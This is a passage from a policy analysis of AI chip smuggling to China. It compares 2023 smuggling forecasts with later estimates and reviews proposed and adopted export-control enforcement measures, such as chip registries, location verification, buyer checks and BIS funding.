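Customs data provide evidence independent of press reports and prosecutions. According to Juniewicz's Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips.

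That is more an upper limit on this gap than an estimate of it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, explain that mismatches are normal because China records where goods were made, while the exporter records where it sent them. A server built in Malaysia and sold through another country would therefore show up only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

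Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still think many of these servers contain AI chips. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia enter China at an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Based on the power needs Grunewald gives for the Thai buyer, that would be on the order of a million chips, probably including some from 2026. This is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips through 2025, but much of the data behind the SemiAnalysis estimate is private.

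### Scoring the forecast

All figures below are numbers of chips smuggled in a year. The 2023 forecast's range is a 95 percent interval, and Epoch AI's ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| Year | 2023 forecast, if smugglers made a concerted effort | Grunewald and Fist | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12,500 (restated median) | 140,000 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | 5,500 (150 to 200,000) | no estimate | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

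The restated median for 2024 was too low by a factor of 11 compared with Grunewald and Fist's own later estimate, and by a factor of nearly 14 compared with Epoch AI's. For 2025, the companion report's central figure was too low by a factor of about 50, and Epoch AI's median is above even the report's upper bound. On the report's curve, the chance of a total of 280,000 or more was less than 2 percent, and the chance of reaching even 110,000, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, was only about 5 percent. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 216,000 for 2025, which is also above the upper bound, but his estimate builds on the CNAS figure for 2024.

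The forecast correctly warned of smuggling well above the hundreds of chips then entering China, but it underestimated the amount. Grunewald and Aird expected actual smuggling to fall below their conditional figures, so the miss is larger if readers judge the forecast as an unconditional prediction.

The forecast may have been too low partly because almost nobody in 2023 foresaw how many AI chips the world would produce. The top of the working paper's range was about 4 percent of 2025 production. If that was around 200,000 chips, the forecasters expected world output of about 5 million, and their central estimate of 5,500 was about 0.1 percent of it. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly 3 percent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, more than 25 times the share the forecast implied. The comparison is rough because it sets several years' accumulated capacity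 against one year's output of chips. Underestimating world output therefore explains a factor of perhaps two in a fiftyfold miss.

The size of each operation explains more of the underestimate. Grunewald and Aird's figure of two cloud fronts was about right, but they assumed each would buy 8,000 chips a year, whereas OBON allegedly bought about 40,000 and Megaspeed imported even more. They then increased the error by lowering their cloud-front result of 14,000 chips to an overall estimate of 5,500.

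### Which routes the smugglers used

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list. Megaspeed most closely matches the cloud-front route because it has a real rental business with real customers and placed bulk orders directly with Nvidia. But even if all 50,000 missing chips went to China, it would have diverted only 37 percent of its purchases, compared with 80 percent in the 2023 model. Aperia, as an official cloud partner, also fits the cloud-front route if the charges are true.

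The Supermicro case fits the 2023 models less well. The buyer ordered in bulk, as a cloud front would, but prosecutors say it could not have stored or used the servers it bought, so it had little real business to disguise the purchases. It relied on false documents, replicas and help from insiders at the manufacturer. Neither model included such insiders. Janford Realtor and the Malaysian company in The Information's report are ordinary examples of the shell-company route.

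Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that the shell-company route was the only large one in 2024. That now looks too high, since the Supermicro scheme was apparently already running. Small dealers may still have brought in most of the chips that year. Epoch AI assumes that half the Supermicro chips and 80 percent of the missing Megaspeed chips were B200s, which smugglers began moving in 2025. On that assumption, the two cases account for at most about 50,000 chips in 2024, compared with the roughly 118,000 that the shell-company model implies. Large schemes also leave more records for investigators to find, so they probably make up a larger share of the list than of the trade.

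Grunewald and Aird may also have been wrong to rate the United States as a poor place for smugglers to buy chips. The Tampa, Los Angeles and Houston prosecutions all concern goods allegedly shipped, or meant to be shipped, from the country to China. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips.

### Nvidia's denial and the unproven charges

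In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This admission confirms that smuggling happens but does not establish its scale. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) also reports that Huang said he had learned of the government's Megaspeed investigation in 2024, before his denial. He still maintains that Nvidia followed the export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026) and says it cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

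The estimate of how many chips were smuggled still depends mainly on allegations. Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that the Supermicro scheme was invented, but it does not establish that 80,000 chips reached China. A stricter count would leave out Megaspeed and, for Supermicro, include only the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say reached China in spring 2025. That would reduce Epoch AI's two-year total from 157,000 chips to about 43,000, with nothing added for undetected smuggling. The lower total is still more than the two central forecasts combined, 18,000, and falls within the 2023 working paper's range of thousands to tens of thousands a year. So the finding that the central forecasts were too low does not depend on Megaspeed or the detection rate, although the size of the error does.

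### How much the smuggling matters

Grunewald does not think smuggling has made the export controls ineffective, and Fist took a similar view in the 2025 testimony. Epoch AI's figures give this view some support. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's, China has about 9 percent of the world's capacity with them and about 6 percent without them. It would presumably have far more if Nvidia could sell there freely.

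Chinese companies also get around the limits by renting chips abroad, which the forecast does not cover. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of the computing capacity available to China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complains of both.

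In 2023, Fist and Grunewald called smuggling tolerable if it supplied less than one frontier laboratory would need. Smuggling on this scale is still far above that level. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled capacity is about equal to the capacity that xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the end of 2025.

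## The enforcement gaps Fist named and what has been done about them

Before the largest smuggling cases became public, Fist and several co-authors had described most of the weaknesses that smugglers exploited. Between October 2023 and June 2025, they proposed remedies that BIS, Congress and the chip makers could adopt. Most of these remedies were still proposals in early December 2026, although BIS and Nvidia had begun to act that autumn.

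### A registry of exported chips

In their 2023 CNAS working paper, Fist and Grunewald wrote that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. They proposed a registry in which exporters would report each controlled chip under a licence that BIS would normally approve, and owners would report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed.

Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random from the registry and give their owners short notice of an inspection. To save money, owners could mail the chips to one of about 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world. Staff would check each chip for tampering, plug it into a scanner to read its ID, and return it within a day or two. If an owner failed to produce a chip, BIS could open an investigation or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

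The aim was to detect large-scale smuggling, not every missing chip, so a small sample would do. Suppose the registry lists S chips and N of them have gone to China. A chip chosen at random is in its proper place with probability 1 − N/S, and n chips are all in place with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. To have a chance p of finding at least one missing chip, BIS must inspect enough chips to bring that second probability down to 1 − p:

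n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 chips are missing from a stock of 1 million and p is 0.9, the formula gives ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229 inspections. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year. The last row of the table applies the formula to Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, assuming a stock of 10 million chips.

| Chips in the registry | Chips missing | Inspections for a 90 percent chance of finding one |
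|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | about 2,300 |
| 10 million | 280,000 | 81 |

If the registry had existed and worked as planned, BIS could therefore have detected smuggling on the scale of 2025 with fewer than a hundred inspections. But the formula holds only if the registry is complete, the sample is random and nobody deceives the inspectors. It also counts every missing chip as smuggled. If one chip in a thousand were missing for innocent reasons, such as an unreported breakdown, a round of 229 inspections would have about a 20 percent chance of finding at least one such chip. BIS would need to investigate each missing chip before concluding that it had been smuggled.

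Smugglers have found ways to deceive inspectors. The buyer in the 2,400-chip Malaysian order kept the chips on display for some weeks before shipping them on, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly used replicas. A replica would fail the plug-in scan, and a buyer who had already shipped the chips could not mail in a chip on request. But the Malaysian buyer would have passed any inspection in those first weeks, so BIS would need to keep sampling for as long as the chips remained useful.

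Fist and Grunewald also assumed that the deadline would be too short for a smuggler to bring a chip back from China. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have since judged that mail-in inspections are not secure enough, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers.

Cost was a smaller obstacle. Fist and Grunewald estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million and that a full programme with capacity for 30,000 inspections a year would cost $10 million to $12 million. The inspections would barely disrupt data centres, which would have to remove about one chip in 2,000 each year, compared with roughly 100 in 2,000 that would fail anyway.

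Fist and co-authors proposed the registry to BIS again in February 2024, in CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a response to the October 2023 rules. They also suggested grouping countries by their risk of chip diversion. They acknowledged that enforcement could achieve only so much, because a specialised AI model, such as one that classifies images, might need only tens or hundreds of controlled chips, and it would be very hard to stop so few from being smuggled.

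In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist proposed a simpler version, a requirement to notify BIS when chips change hands. This would cost little and give investigators a last known owner to question. But a smuggler would not file the notice, so BIS would still need some way to check for unreported transfers.

BIS had no such registry in October 2026. In the interview with Tavenner, CSET's Jacob Feldgoise listed what BIS uses to find diverted chips: trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and overseas checks. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a particular smuggler but don't show where the rest of the chips are.

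### Location verification by signal delay

An inspection shows where a chip is only on the day it takes place. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, describes a location check that officials or chip makers could repeat as often as they liked. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret cryptographic key. The server measures how long the reply takes, and because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

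Their example is a server in Australia checking chips sold to Indonesia. Suppose the server is in Darwin, just over 4,000 kilometres from the nearest part of the Chinese coast. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 30 milliseconds, the chip is at most 3,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. The check doesn't reveal the chip's exact address or what it is computing.

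The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it from a chip could install it on a computer in Indonesia, which would answer the server while the chip ran in China. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri thought the security features on Nvidia's chips would probably not withstand an attacker with physical access, and noted that Nvidia treats "sophisticated physical attacks" on that generation of chips as out of scope.

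If a chip never connects to the server, its location cannot be verified, but that does not prove it is in China. Someone also has to notice that it is not connecting. For reasons like these, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining the delay check with a central registry. It found that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap, and Fist and his two co-authors cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop one.

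They also wanted to give chip makers a commercial reason to add the feature. They suggested that the Commerce Department normally approve exports to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam if the chips could verify their location, and normally refuse them otherwise.

### The Chip Security Act and the industry's objections

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require security mechanisms on controlled chips before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The draft allowed facility inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

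On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval they needed, Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), said it was the first time Scott had signalled support for the bills. None of the three was law by 4 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

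Even if the bill passes, its effect will depend largely on which methods the Commerce Department accepts. Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. The CSET researchers compared five kinds of method and concluded that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks were good enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. The researchers found inventory tools insufficiently secure, so if exporters could comply by monitoring inventory, smugglers could defeat the checks more easily.

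The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster's account has nothing in writing to support it, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

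Nvidia has since made it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it made the tool compulsory for neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool uses signal delays and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By comparison, Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The new requirement should widen the coverage, but it applies to cloud companies, so it does not cover a shell company that buys from a reseller.

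Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair point about rented chips, but it does not apply to smuggled ones.

Foreign customers may not trust chips that report to an American server. The CAIS Action Fund replies that signal-delay checks protect privacy, and that BIS could approve more exports if it could verify where chips went. The privacy argument is reasonable for a check that measures only distance, but it would be harder to make for the stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027, under which a chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri described a similar idea in 2024, in which chips would stop working when their licence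 ran out, but said they did not advocate letting anyone shut chips down remotely at will.

### Checks on buyers

Exporters screen buyers against the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of organisations. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri pointed out that smugglers can register new companies far faster than BIS can list them. An exporter can therefore comply with the list and still sell to a smuggler, and has little commercial reason to look further.

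Fist and Grunewald's answer in 2023 was a licence or reporting requirement for high-volume exports. BIS would normally approve the sale, on condition that the seller had, for example:

- visited the end user's premises before or after shipment;
- had staff in the United States approve the sale;
- made the buyer agree by contract not to resell chips without the licence BIS required.

To limit the paperwork, BIS could review each end user once and then allow unlimited sales to it. Fist and Grunewald also wanted governments in the likely transit countries to check end users themselves, because BIS had made only about 1,000 such checks worldwide in 2021, across all kinds of goods. It made nine-tenths of them after the goods had shipped.

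These measures targeted large buyers, the weak point in both the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. A visit before the sale might have revealed that the Thai buyer had nowhere to put $2.5 billion worth of servers. Visits are less useful when the seller's own employees are part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro, or when the seller's account of its visits is unreliable, as Nvidia's may have been in the Megaspeed case.

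Nvidia tightened its checks in November 2026. It began asking neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needed before allocating chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). It also announced physical inspections of overseas sites, as Udinmwen reported in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). A new compliance chief will report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

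This is close to what Fist and Grunewald had asked the government to require three years earlier. But Nvidia announced most of it in the week Huang was due to testify before Congress, and a company can drop a voluntary policy once the political pressure eases. A licence condition would be harder to drop and would also bind server makers and other chip companies.

### Money, staff and whistleblowers

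In 2023 Fist and Grunewald asked Congress for about $57 million more a year for BIS, starting in fiscal year 2025. Of this, $10 million to $12 million was for the registry and inspections, and the remaining $45 million or so was to modernise BIS's enforcement technology, as CSIS had recommended. After inflation, BIS's core budget for export controls had grown only about 2.5 percent since 2020, although its responsibilities had expanded considerably.

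By 2025 BIS's budget was $191 million, and the request that year was for $313 million. The $122 million difference is about twice what Fist and Grunewald had sought. Over two years, the buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly bought servers worth 13 times BIS's annual budget. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible with BIS's resources. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market is growing faster than the bureaucracy meant to contain it.

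Enforcement depends on willingness as well as money. In November 2026 Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, had been the only cabinet official to resist President Trump's attempts to crack down on shipments of banned chips to China through other countries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify*. If the report is accurate, extra investigators would have achieved less than Fist and Grunewald hoped, because their proposals assumed a bureau that wanted to enforce the rules but lacked the means.

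In 2025, Grunewald and Fist supported rewards for whistleblowers, which are a cheaper way to find smugglers. Rewards would be more useful against large schemes, such as the alleged one at Supermicro, which involve many people who might talk, than against a small trader working alone. The whistleblower bill was not among the three chip bills that Scott cleared for the defence package.

### Renting chips and buying them legally

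Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent controlled chips in data centres abroad without breaking US rules. Fist raised the issue in the June 2023 Foreign Policy article. The February 2024 comment to BIS called for a strategy to align the rules on rented computing power with those on chips. In the December 2024 paper, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri cited the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to limit China's access to American cloud services, as an example of the restrictions Washington was considering, but did not recommend it.

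BIS announced its own rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Faisal reports that overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. If these are the same points BIS uses to classify chips, an H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A frontier laboratory needs far more than that, so the rule could have a large effect if customers cannot get around it by renting smaller amounts from several companies.

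The rule targets countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, but Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide, according to Martin. Nvidia had earlier told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, as Udinmwen reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). A company could meet that requirement and still rent nearly half its capacity to Chinese customers.

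Chinese-owned companies might also buy chips for data centres inside the United States. Fist did not list this among the gaps in the 2023 and 2024 CNAS papers, and the remedies those papers propose would do little about it. A registry of exported chips would not include chips that never left the country, and a location check would show them where they were supposed to be. The November rule covers data centres overseas.

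A year after Fist's last proposals on location verification, the US government opened another legal route by allowing H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips. The approvals are now in dispute. According to the Washington Examiner, Axios reported that Lutnick approved chip sales to Chinese buyers after learning of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive.

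Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the bills Scott cleared, would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
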